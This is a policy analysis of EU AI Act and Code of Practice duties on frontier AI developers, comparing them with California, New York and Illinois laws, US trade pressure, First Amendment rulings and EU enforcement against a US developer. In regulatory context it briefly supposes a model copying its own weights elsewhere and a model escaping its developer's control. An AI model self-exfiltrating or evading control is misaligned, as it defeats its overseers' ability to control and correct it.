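Suppose criminals break into a hospital's computers on 1 March, and on 10 March the developer finds logs suggesting that they used its model. The report is due by 15 March. Anyone can check whether it arrived, but the developer might say that a junior engineer saw the logs on the 10th and nobody understood them until the 14th. It might also dispute whether the breach was "serious". A developer can therefore still contest whether and when an exact deadline was triggered, but that is a much narrower dispute than one about whether it took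 reasonable care.

### The duties compared

The table rates each duty as the Act and the Code together define it. The ratings and the likely objections are judgements.

| Duty | Bright line or open | Who judges | Closeness to speech | Likeliest US objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission above 10²⁵ operations (Article 52) | Bright line | Developer counts, Commission can check | None | Falls mainly on American companies |
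| Accept designation below the threshold (Article 51) | Open | Commission | None | Arbitrary |
| Keep documentation (Article 53) | Mostly bright line | AI Office | Low | Paperwork, trade secrets |
| Adopt a copyright policy (Article 53) | Mixed | Developer, then AI Office | Low | European law applied to American training |
| Publish a summary of training content (Article 53) | Mostly bright line | AI Office, and the public can read it | Low | Trade secrets |
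| Evaluate the model (Article 55) | Open | Developer and outside evaluators, then AI Office | Depends on the risk | Cost, delay |
| Assess and reduce risks (Article 55) | Open | Developer, then AI Office | High for manipulation, low for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Uncertainty, and censorship for manipulation |
| Report serious incidents (Article 55) | Exact deadlines, open triggers | Developer, then AI Office | Low | Disclosure to a foreign authority |
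| Keep the model secure (Article 55) | Open in the Act, detailed in the Code | Developer, then AI Office | None | Disclosure to a foreign authority |

Two of these duties are worth examining in detail because one is far easier to attack than the other, even though both are open standards in the Act.

### Protecting a model from theft

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so theft endangers other people as well as the company.

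Under the Code, the developer first names the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such an outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. "Insiders" covers employees and the model itself, in case it tries to copy its own weights elsewhere.

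The developer must then put defences in place. Many are specific, such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, multi-factor authentication, and a check at least every six months of who has access. The developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, but it has to explain why. An inspector could quickly check whether most of these defences are in place, but whether they would stop a determined attacker is a matter of judgement.

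The security duty has a purpose even though companies already want to guard their most valuable asset, because a company's own interest covers only its own losses. Without the duty, it may spend too little to prevent harm that thieves would do to others. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, so companies don't have to guard a model when thieves could download a more capable one for free.

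The stronger objection is about national security. A developer must describe its defences to a foreign authority, and a leak from Brussels would help thieves. The Code allows redactions that a developer's national security laws require, and the AI Act makes the information confidential. These protections are incomplete because confidentiality rules don't stop hackers. The AI Office could reduce the danger by inspecting the most sensitive details at the company without keeping copies.

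The censorship charge doesn't obviously apply to this duty. The US government would also find it awkward to oppose the duty's purpose. Nagrath worries that compliance costs will help China catch up with American developers, but theft by a Chinese rival would help China more directly.

### Assessing harmful manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods, and damage to democratic processes as a possible result. Some of this conduct, such as deceiving a bank's customers, may already be a crime. But persuading voters is usually lawful and often admirable, so the definition covers some ordinary political activity.

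Because manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers for it. It might ask 1,000 people to discuss a proposed tax with the model and another 1,000 to read a leaflet by a professional campaigner. Suppose support for the tax rises by eight percentage points in the first group and four in the second. The model was twice as persuasive, but that doesn't show that it manipulated anyone, because it may have persuaded people by answering their questions, which a leaflet can't do. The developer has to decide when persuasion becomes distortion and how much is too much. The law sets no limit on persuasion, so the Commission can't check the model against one as it could check Temu's toys against a legal limit on chemicals.

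A developer that judges the risk too high must reduce it. It could stop single customers from running thousands of automated conversations, or train the model to avoid false statements. It could also make the model refuse to write political messages tailored to a reader's personality. If the developer used the same model worldwide, an American campaign would lose a lawful tool because of a European rule. A critic could then say that a regulator with the power to fine an American company had changed what Americans can say with its product. This could happen without any European official asking for the change, and the documents about TikTok's rules show no such request either.

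The Code also requires the developer's report to the AI Office to include the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and to list the topics on which the developer intends the model to refuse instructions. American critics could see that list as a set of subjects on which Brussels might demand more refusals, but it would also show whether a company was suppressing one side of a debate.

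The EU can reasonably answer that the duty concerns what a model can do, not which opinions it expresses, and that a developer can test the model on both sides of a question. Limits on mass automation don't single out any view, so they would satisfy the restriction Husovec would place on the Commission's demands to platforms. The Code also encourages developers to find measures that reduce a risk without removing useful abilities. But these answers depend on how companies and the AI Office behave. The text does not rule out the refusals a critic would fear, and a cautious company might choose them because they are easy to show to a regulator.

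### The four named risks and the DSA's list

The other three compulsory risks are very different from anything in the DSA. They are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation overlaps most clearly with the DSA's four headings, through the one on civic discourse and elections. That heading also covers public security, which the weapons and cyber risks affect, but the concern with those risks is the consequences of an attack rather than the effect of a post.

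A second list in the Code overlaps much more with the DSA. When developers look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones, they must draw on examples that include public mental health, democratic processes and "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". An opponent could quote that phrase effectively, since hateful or false statements are often lawful.

Under the Code, a risk on this second list counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The list includes sexual images of children and of people who did not consent, such as those Grok produced in January, but xAI could argue that weaker models can make them too, so the risk is not specific to advanced ones. The same argument would exclude a lot of routine misinformation, which protects speech but also narrows the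 Code's reach.

### The risk to fundamental rights

The provisions on fundamental rights can support opposite conclusions. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on these rights, and the Code names freedom of expression as one of the interests at risk. A model could therefore raise a concern under the Code either by refusing to discuss lawful political subjects or by producing harassment on a large scale. Reducing one of these risks may increase the other, and neither the Act nor the Code gives a method for choosing between them. Palumbo's objection that such choices belong to the legislature applies here too.

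The duties on rights are less exposed in practice than those on manipulation. Rights are not among the four compulsory risks, so the duties apply only if a developer concludes that its model poses a systemic risk to them. The developer can also use criteria other than capability tiers if tiers don't suit the risk.

Frontier developers' duties are also easy to confuse with the "fundamental rights impact assessment" in Article 27, which applies to certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as systems for deciding who gets a job or a public service. An American developer does not have to complete this assessment merely because it supplies the underlying model. Uuk reports that the requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is consulting on a template until 15 January 2027.

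### What Americans have objected to

The most direct US government attack on the Code came in April 2025, before the Code was finished. The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments that they should not adopt the draft in its current form (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025, *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*). The Mission called the draft "excessively burdensome", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*. PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Pushes EU to Delay AI Regulations* (2025) reports a second objection, that the Code could stifle innovation. The Mission also complained that parts of the draft had no basis in the AI Act.

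None of these reported complaints concerns speech, although the draft dealt with risks to democracy and the administration was already attacking the DSA as censorship. The letter may contain points the press did not report, but if officials had thought censorship was their best argument against the Code, they would probably have made it prominent.

American trade groups also focus on money. NetChoice, which represents large technology companies, praised the US Trade Representative for including the AI Act in its 2025 report on foreign trade barriers. The ICLE, a law and economics centre, told the same office that the AI Act was one of several EU laws that each cost, or would probably cost, major American technology companies more than $100 million a year in compliance. The ICLE was urging the US government to treat these laws as trade barriers, and its figure covers the whole Act, including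 the rules on high-risk systems.

Nagrath, writing for the think tank ITIF, argues that because the law calculates fines on worldwide turnover, a company with other large businesses could pay far more than its AI products earn. Her example is Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in the 2025 financial year but earns only about $13 billion a year from AI. She cites a maximum fine of 7%, but that applies to banned uses of AI. The limit for developers of general-purpose models is 3%, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft. The lower limit weakens her argument but does not refute it, because the fine would still be about 65% of Microsoft's AI revenue on her figures.

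President Trump has also objected on grounds of sovereignty. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). He warned against rules that "control and stifle" the technology. He was speaking about international regulation in general and did not name the AI Act, but the principle would cover a European rule that applies to American developers.

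This record fits the pattern in the DMA and digital tax cases, where officials matched their accusation to the subject of the measure. It is weaker evidence than those cases because the Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The accusation could change with the first decision. Critics could object on free speech grounds much more easily to a finding that a chatbot was too persuasive before an election than to a fine for late incident reports.

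### Who signed the Code and why

Most of the large American developers signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including IBM but no Chinese developers. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, so the list has become shorter, but the big companies that Euronews named are all still on it after more than a year of pressure from Washington.

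Signing the Code doesn't prove that developers like the rules. Signatories could reportedly expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The Commission also promises them a lighter administrative burden than companies that prove compliance another way. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained the power to fine developers, OpenAI explained how its safety work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

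Meta refused to sign the code. Its global policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said in February 2025 that the company would not sign it as then drafted (Euronews, 2025). After the final version appeared in July, he said that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. His objection is close to the US Mission's complaint and concerns open standards and the authority to write them, not censorship. Meta remains bound by the Act itself, and in August 2026 it accepted a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*).

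xAI's choice is the most revealing. In July 2025 Musk's company signed the safety and security chapter and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said that it "supports AI safety", in a statement that The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes. Outlook Business (2025) reports that it considered the other rules harmful. Musk is one of the DSA's fiercest critics, yet his company accepted the chapter that contains harmful manipulation and "false content". It rejected the chapters with more checkable duties and less connection to speech.

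That choice counts against the idea that AI developers mainly fear vague rules or rules that touch on speech. Copyright and transparency rules can force a company to reveal or pay for something, whereas the safety chapter lets it set its own level of acceptable risk. A developer that already tests its models may find the safety chapter much less burdensome. Enforcement could change that, because an open standard is easy to meet only while the regulator accepts the company's reading of it.

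### What the 2026 AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, a July 2026 law that delayed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, shows that the EU will amend the Act under pressure. The delayed rules cover uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and many of the organisations they affect are European.

The Omnibus did not delay the core duties of frontier developers. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and none are in Article 53. Fines for developers of general-purpose models could also begin on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. The US Mission had directed its 2025 letter at the Code for these models, so the rules that Washington attacked most directly kept their dates while others were delayed. This suggests that European concerns about competitiveness contributed more to the delay than US pressure did, though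 both favoured it.

Article 55 of the Act leaves so much to the Code that a weaker Code would reduce what developers have to do, even if legislators never amended the Act. Opponents understood this during the drafting. In March 2025, European lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared that lobbying by American companies and pressure from the Trump administration would dilute its rules for frontier models, according to Fortune (2025). A report described by Euronews (2025) found that civil society groups, publishers and small companies had limited access to the process, and that participation in workshops was mostly restricted to voting on questions with emojis.

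The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks later than planned. In doing so it rejected the demand to abandon the project, but the delay and the extra access for large companies make it hard to know what concessions those companies won before the text was final. The legislature would have to debate a change to Article 55 in public, while a change to the Code could attract much less attention, especially if it only altered what counts as an "appropriate" test.

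## What US law and policy ask of the same developers

California already requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, whether or not they sell in Europe. New York will require both from January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly audit in 2028. The White House has spent the past year trying to override state AI laws, so it opposes binding rules at home as well as abroad. The EU therefore can't count on similar American laws to protect its own from US opposition.

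### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026 and became the model for the other two laws. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties apply to large developers, those that together with affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

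A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
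- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part.

This is a self-assessment duty, because the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but the state has much less to judge than the AI Office does under the EU's version. Suppose a company commits in its framework to withhold any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If the company releases such a model anyway, California's attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework. If the company had published a much laxer framework, the attorney general would have no obvious way to challenge it, whereas the AI Office can reject a level of risk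 that the developer considers acceptable. The California Legislature also capped fines at $1 million per violation, and only large developers can be fined.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this, including the definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* calls it the first major state AI legislation to pass despite that order. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the act before it took effect, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

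New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original limits were ten times higher, and the amendment lowered them to bring the law closer to California's. California's legislators had also reduced their maximum fine from $10 million while SB 53 was still a bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They did so before Trump's order, so bargaining within the state explains California's cut better than federal pressure does.

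Illinois went further, with little opposition. The state's House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties on frameworks and audits start a year later. From then on, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars them from tying the auditor's fee to the audit's result.

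The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. A favorable report would therefore show that a company follows its framework, but not that its models are safe. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the audits Illinois has adopted with those under the DSA, the European law that Washington calls censorship.

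### Where the state laws and the EU's duties differ

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue needed for the strictest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
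| Manipulation is a named risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Company describes how it uses third parties | Same as California | Yearly audit of compliance |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

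Both the Code and the state laws cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Only the Code covers harmful manipulation, so the EU cannot point to a similar requirement in the state laws when it defends the duty that is easiest to attack as censorship.

The Code and the state laws differ even on the subjects they share. If a foreign rival stole a model's weights, the Code would require the developer to report it to the AI Office within five days. The state laws treat the theft itself as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the same company might have nothing to report in the US. The state laws can be stricter about deaths. If a model escaped its developer's control and killed someone, New York would require a report within three days, compared with ten under the Code.

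The fines differ most. A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, and California would have to prove 600 violations to fine it as much. American companies can therefore accept SB 53's duties and still have good reason to fight similar duties in Europe.

California requires more openness than the EU in one respect, because developers must publish their transparency reports on their websites, whereas the AI Act requires similar disclosures directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). This weakens any complaint that the EU's reports inevitably expose trade secrets, although California lets companies redact their secrets, while the AI Office receives an unredacted framework under the Code.

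The state laws also apply to foreign developers. They cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which is effectively every major frontier developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A French company with enough revenue and computing power would have to file a report with California about a model it trained in Paris. California therefore acts as a host state, as the EU does, and an American official who objects to European jurisdiction over American models would have to explain why California may regulate French ones.

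### The White House against the states

Congress has repeatedly considered blocking state AI laws but has not yet done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Trump then tried to achieve part of this without Congress through Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

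The order also directed the Commerce Department to look for state laws that may violate the First Amendment by compelling AI developers to disclose information. The administration could raise the same free speech objection to a European duty to publish a technical report, although its reported objections to the EU's draft Code were about cost and innovation.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act on 14 May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the Act but before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, said that the new law had lost "many important safety and testing requirements". The episode shows that a lawsuit can contribute to a repeal without the government winning it. It is weak evidence of how a frontier safety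 law would fare in court, because Colorado's original law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to do this. By late November neither the task force nor the proposed statement had led to a court ruling.

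The order matters to the EU mainly because the administration used it to threaten US states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money. If the administration rejects a duty that Illinois imposes, the EU is unlikely to win acceptance of the same duty by pointing out that Illinois has it too.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

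The accord shows that the White House does not consider outside scrutiny of AI companies unreasonable in itself, so its objection to the EU's rules must be narrower. It could argue that companies should volunteer for such checks rather than be compelled by foreign governments, and that the accord makes foreign rules unnecessary. A European regulator would reply that a company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, which is the usual reason for making a duty binding.

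### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, would make similar duties compulsory for developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

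The argument over the bill is mostly about its effect on state laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covered. On 19 November Trahan proposed making federal law a floor instead, replacing weaker state laws and leaving stricter ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

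Support for duties on frontier developers does not divide neatly along party lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a 1 December debate at which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, described his proposal for published safety protocols and incident reports. He opposed a three-year bar on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wanted a single national standard because companies otherwise have to follow conflicting definitions and requirements.

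Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, both Democrats, introduced a different bill on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. Fines for a single violation could reach California's maximum after four days and about $91 million after a year. That would be more than a token fine, though for a large company it is still far below the EU's 3%.

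Another proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would go well beyond EU law by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September.

Unless the present Congress passes these bills before it ends in early January, they will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will be friendlier, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump could probably still block a bill he strongly opposed, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

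A federal law on frontier safety would help the EU more than the state laws do, because the US government could hardly call audits and incident reports foreign to American practice while requiring them itself. It could still object to the EU's fines or insist that complying with the American law should be enough. The new Congress would also have limited influence over retaliation, because the president's trade representative runs Section 301 investigations.

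### What the First Amendment allows

American courts have ruled on duties that closely resemble the DSA's. The First Amendment does not bind the EU, but these rulings help show which European duties an American could oppose on principle.

Forcing a company to publish something can violate its freedom of speech just as a ban can. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, courts have been more lenient when a government requires a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its products or services. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to a rule that makes a company express an opinion on a contested subject. The government must then show that it has a compelling reason for the rule and has chosen the least restrictive way to act on it, and it usually loses.

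*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law on children's online safety. The law required companies, before offering a new service that children were likely to use, to report on whether its design could expose children to harmful or "potentially harmful" content and to plan how to reduce the risk. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that companies had to give an opinion on which lawful speech could harm children and then had a strong incentive to restrict that speech, so the state was using them as censors. The court also said California could have encouraged parents to use content filters instead.

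California's duty was close to what Article 34 of the DSA requires for the protection of minors. It did not survive legal challenge, even though companies had to submit their reports only to the state, not to the public. The House committee's censorship charge therefore has more support in American law than the quality of its report suggests.

Three weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court considered a requirement that large social media companies report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated each. The court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional too. The judges declined to treat the reports as ordinary factual disclosure because a company that defines hate speech takes a position on a political controversy. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed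 not to enforce the requirement.

xAI has had less success against California's training-data law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about the data they used. The company sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not identified its supposed secrets specifically enough, and that the law asked for facts about datasets and not for the company's opinions of them. The ruling is preliminary and comes from a lower court, so it carries less weight than the other two.

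### Reports on biological and cyber risk

A duty to report on biological or cyber risk would probably fare better than the duties in the two 2024 cases. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit objected to a duty to report on the risk of children's exposure to disfavoured speech, but remarked that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. Whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is a factual question rather than a matter of political opinion, and preventing mass deaths is a very compelling reason for a government to act.

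The court has also upheld a warning about a physical product. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), it let the California city require phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on exposure to radio waves. The notice was literally true and did not make the shops take sides in a public controversy.

A developer could still challenge a law like SB 53. The framework it requires is partly a statement of the company's own policies, like the reports in *X Corp.*, and deciding that a risk is "catastrophic" takes judgement. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), another federal appeals court struck down a rule requiring companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A product is "DRC conflict free" if it contains no minerals that finance war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court thought the statement made companies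 confess to moral guilt. A developer might make the same argument about having to describe its own product as potentially catastrophic.

Precise drafting would make a safety law harder to challenge in court, though it has not stopped political attacks. The law could require developers to report facts they can check, such as "The model completed six of the ten steps in a simulated attack on a power grid." It could then leave the regulator to judge whether the model poses an unacceptable risk to society, which is a matter of opinion.

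A requirement to report on manipulation would be much harder to defend. A state that copied the EU's duty would be requiring developers to judge when a chatbot's political persuasion becomes harmful, which is close to what California required of websites in the law challenged in *NetChoice*. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, but the developer's own report would be speech either way. Congress and the states are therefore unlikely to adopt a US counterpart to the Code's provisions on manipulation, the part of the Code that most needs one.

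### Does similar law at home protect rules abroad?

A charge of foreign overreach is most persuasive when a foreign government demands something that Americans have rejected for themselves. If California, New York and Illinois require the same companies to assess the same dangers, that charge is weaker. The EU's demand also costs less to meet, because a company that has already written a framework for California can adapt it for the EU. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a "de facto national compliance standard", since developers will release their models nationwide, including in those states.

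The dispute over Google's app store gives reason to doubt that this would restrain Washington. In October 2024, an American judge ordered Google to stop preventing developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its store, in a lawsuit brought by the games company Epic. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. A year later the Commission fined Google partly for restricting what developers could say about such offers, and Trump still called the fine robbery. The cases differed because the Commission also objected to Google's fees and imposed a large fine, but Washington's reaction does not seem to have depended on whether American law prohibited similar conduct.

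Someone can support a duty imposed by California and oppose the same duty imposed by the EU without being inconsistent. Californians can vote out the legislators who passed SB 53, but Americans do not elect EU lawmakers. Californian fines also stay in the United States. The Trump administration does not need this argument to be consistent, because it opposes binding state laws as well.

The companies are more likely to respond to the overlap. They decide whether to comply and how hard to lobby, and having to submit another copy of a report they already write is rarely worth a trade dispute. xAI accepted the Code's safety chapter but has resisted disclosure in both Europe and California. Its resistance seems to have depended more on what it had to disclose than on which government required it.

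The EU could reduce the cost further by accepting an American report where the contents match. Similarly, New York and California can already let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, but neither state's law extends this to foreign standards. A company that reports an incident to the AI Office may therefore have to report it again to both states, on different forms and with different deadlines.

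The overlap could also shrink if Congress overrode the state laws for three years without imposing comparable duties of its own. The EU's rules could then become the main binding safety duties on American frontier developers. Trahan's floor would increase the overlap by adding a federal duty and letting states keep stricter ones.

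## How safety duties are enforced on a developer based abroad

By early December 2026 the AI Office had put formal questions to about 30 AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not announced any model evaluations, corrective measures or fines. The Commission can fine an American developer that refuses to answer, but it can't easily collect the evidence itself, because the models, the test records and most of the people who understand them are in the United States.

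### One case from the first question to the fine

Suppose an American developer has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, and sells access to its newest model through an Irish subsidiary. It reports to the AI Office that the model can exploit known software flaws but can't find new ones. Two months later, university researchers show that the model has found several. The AI Office now suspects the company's risk assessment was inadequate.

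The Commission would start by requesting information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand the documents that the law requires and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Here it would want the raw results of the cyber tests, the instructions the testers gave the model, and an explanation of why nobody ran harder tests. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before this formal demand, the AI Office can also hold an informal discussion with the company, called a "structured dialogue".

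Refusing a request for information is itself a breach (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so the Commission could fine the developer without proving anything about its risk assessment. It is less clear whether this applies to the mildest form of request. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. Mondaq's commentary applies that distinction to AI systems, but says that ignoring a request about a general-purpose model can lead to a fine. A developer could dispute this to gain time.

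US pressure would be hardest to detect at this stage. A US trade official could ask the Commission to keep the matter in informal dialogue, and outsiders would never know that a case had been possible. The US government could also tell the developer that some test results are sensitive for national security, which the Code of Practice accepts as a reason to redact them.

If the answers were insufficient, the AI Office could evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, where member states are represented, so Washington could lobby national governments as well as the Commission. The AI Office can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise it. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but it would be more awkward to drop a case quietly after one.

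Article 92 lets the Commission ask for access to the model through an API or other technical means, including its source code. An ordinary customer account would be of limited use, because the public model might refuse to attack anything. That would show that its safeguards work, but not what the model could do if someone removed them. The AI Office would need a version without safeguards, enough computing power for long tests and probably some help from the company's engineers. Only the developer can supply that version, whereas the Commission's testers could buy phone chargers from Temu without telling the company.

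The Commission can fine a developer that withholds access to a model, but it has no obvious way to take a copy of the model. Mondaq's commentary describes a power to inspect premises in cases about certain AI systems, such as chatbots built by the same company as the underlying model, but it mentions no such power for the models themselves. Even with that power, inspectors at a developer's EU office would be unlikely to find weights stored in the United States.

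The US government could go beyond persuasion and make it illegal for a developer to give the AI Office access to its model. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. A similar rule that also covered access by foreign regulators would force the developer to break either American or European law. The AI Office could avoid part of the conflict by running its tests on the developer's servers, so that the weights stay in the United States.

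Suppose the evaluation confirmed that the model regularly finds new flaws. If this raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level, the Commission could ask the developer under Article 93 to reduce that risk. The company might limit the model's cyber abilities to customers it has vetted. It could also offer commitments that the Commission would make legally binding, like those Meta gave under the DSA. In a serious case, the Commission could ask the company to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

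The developer would have to carry out any such restriction itself, because the Commission cannot switch off a model running in the US. If the developer refused, the Commission's main response would again be a fine. A complete withdrawal would also hurt European companies that had built products on the model, and they would probably lobby against it alongside the US government. The Commission is therefore more likely to ask for a narrow restriction than a complete withdrawal, even when the evidence would support either.

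Article 101 sets the same maximum fine whether a developer makes an inadequate assessment, ignores a request, refuses access or refuses to carry out a measure. For this developer, the maximum would be 3% of €40 billion, or €1.2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it reply. The Commission must then consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under the Code.

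The fine would probably be much lower than the maximum. The Commission's July fine on Google was about 0.25% of its parent company's revenue, and the same share here would be €100 million. By this stage the dispute would be public, and Washington could threaten tariffs, as it did after the Google fine. The Commission could reduce or delay the fine, as it reportedly delayed an earlier one on Google in September 2025. The developer could also appeal to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

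### What the AI Office has done so far

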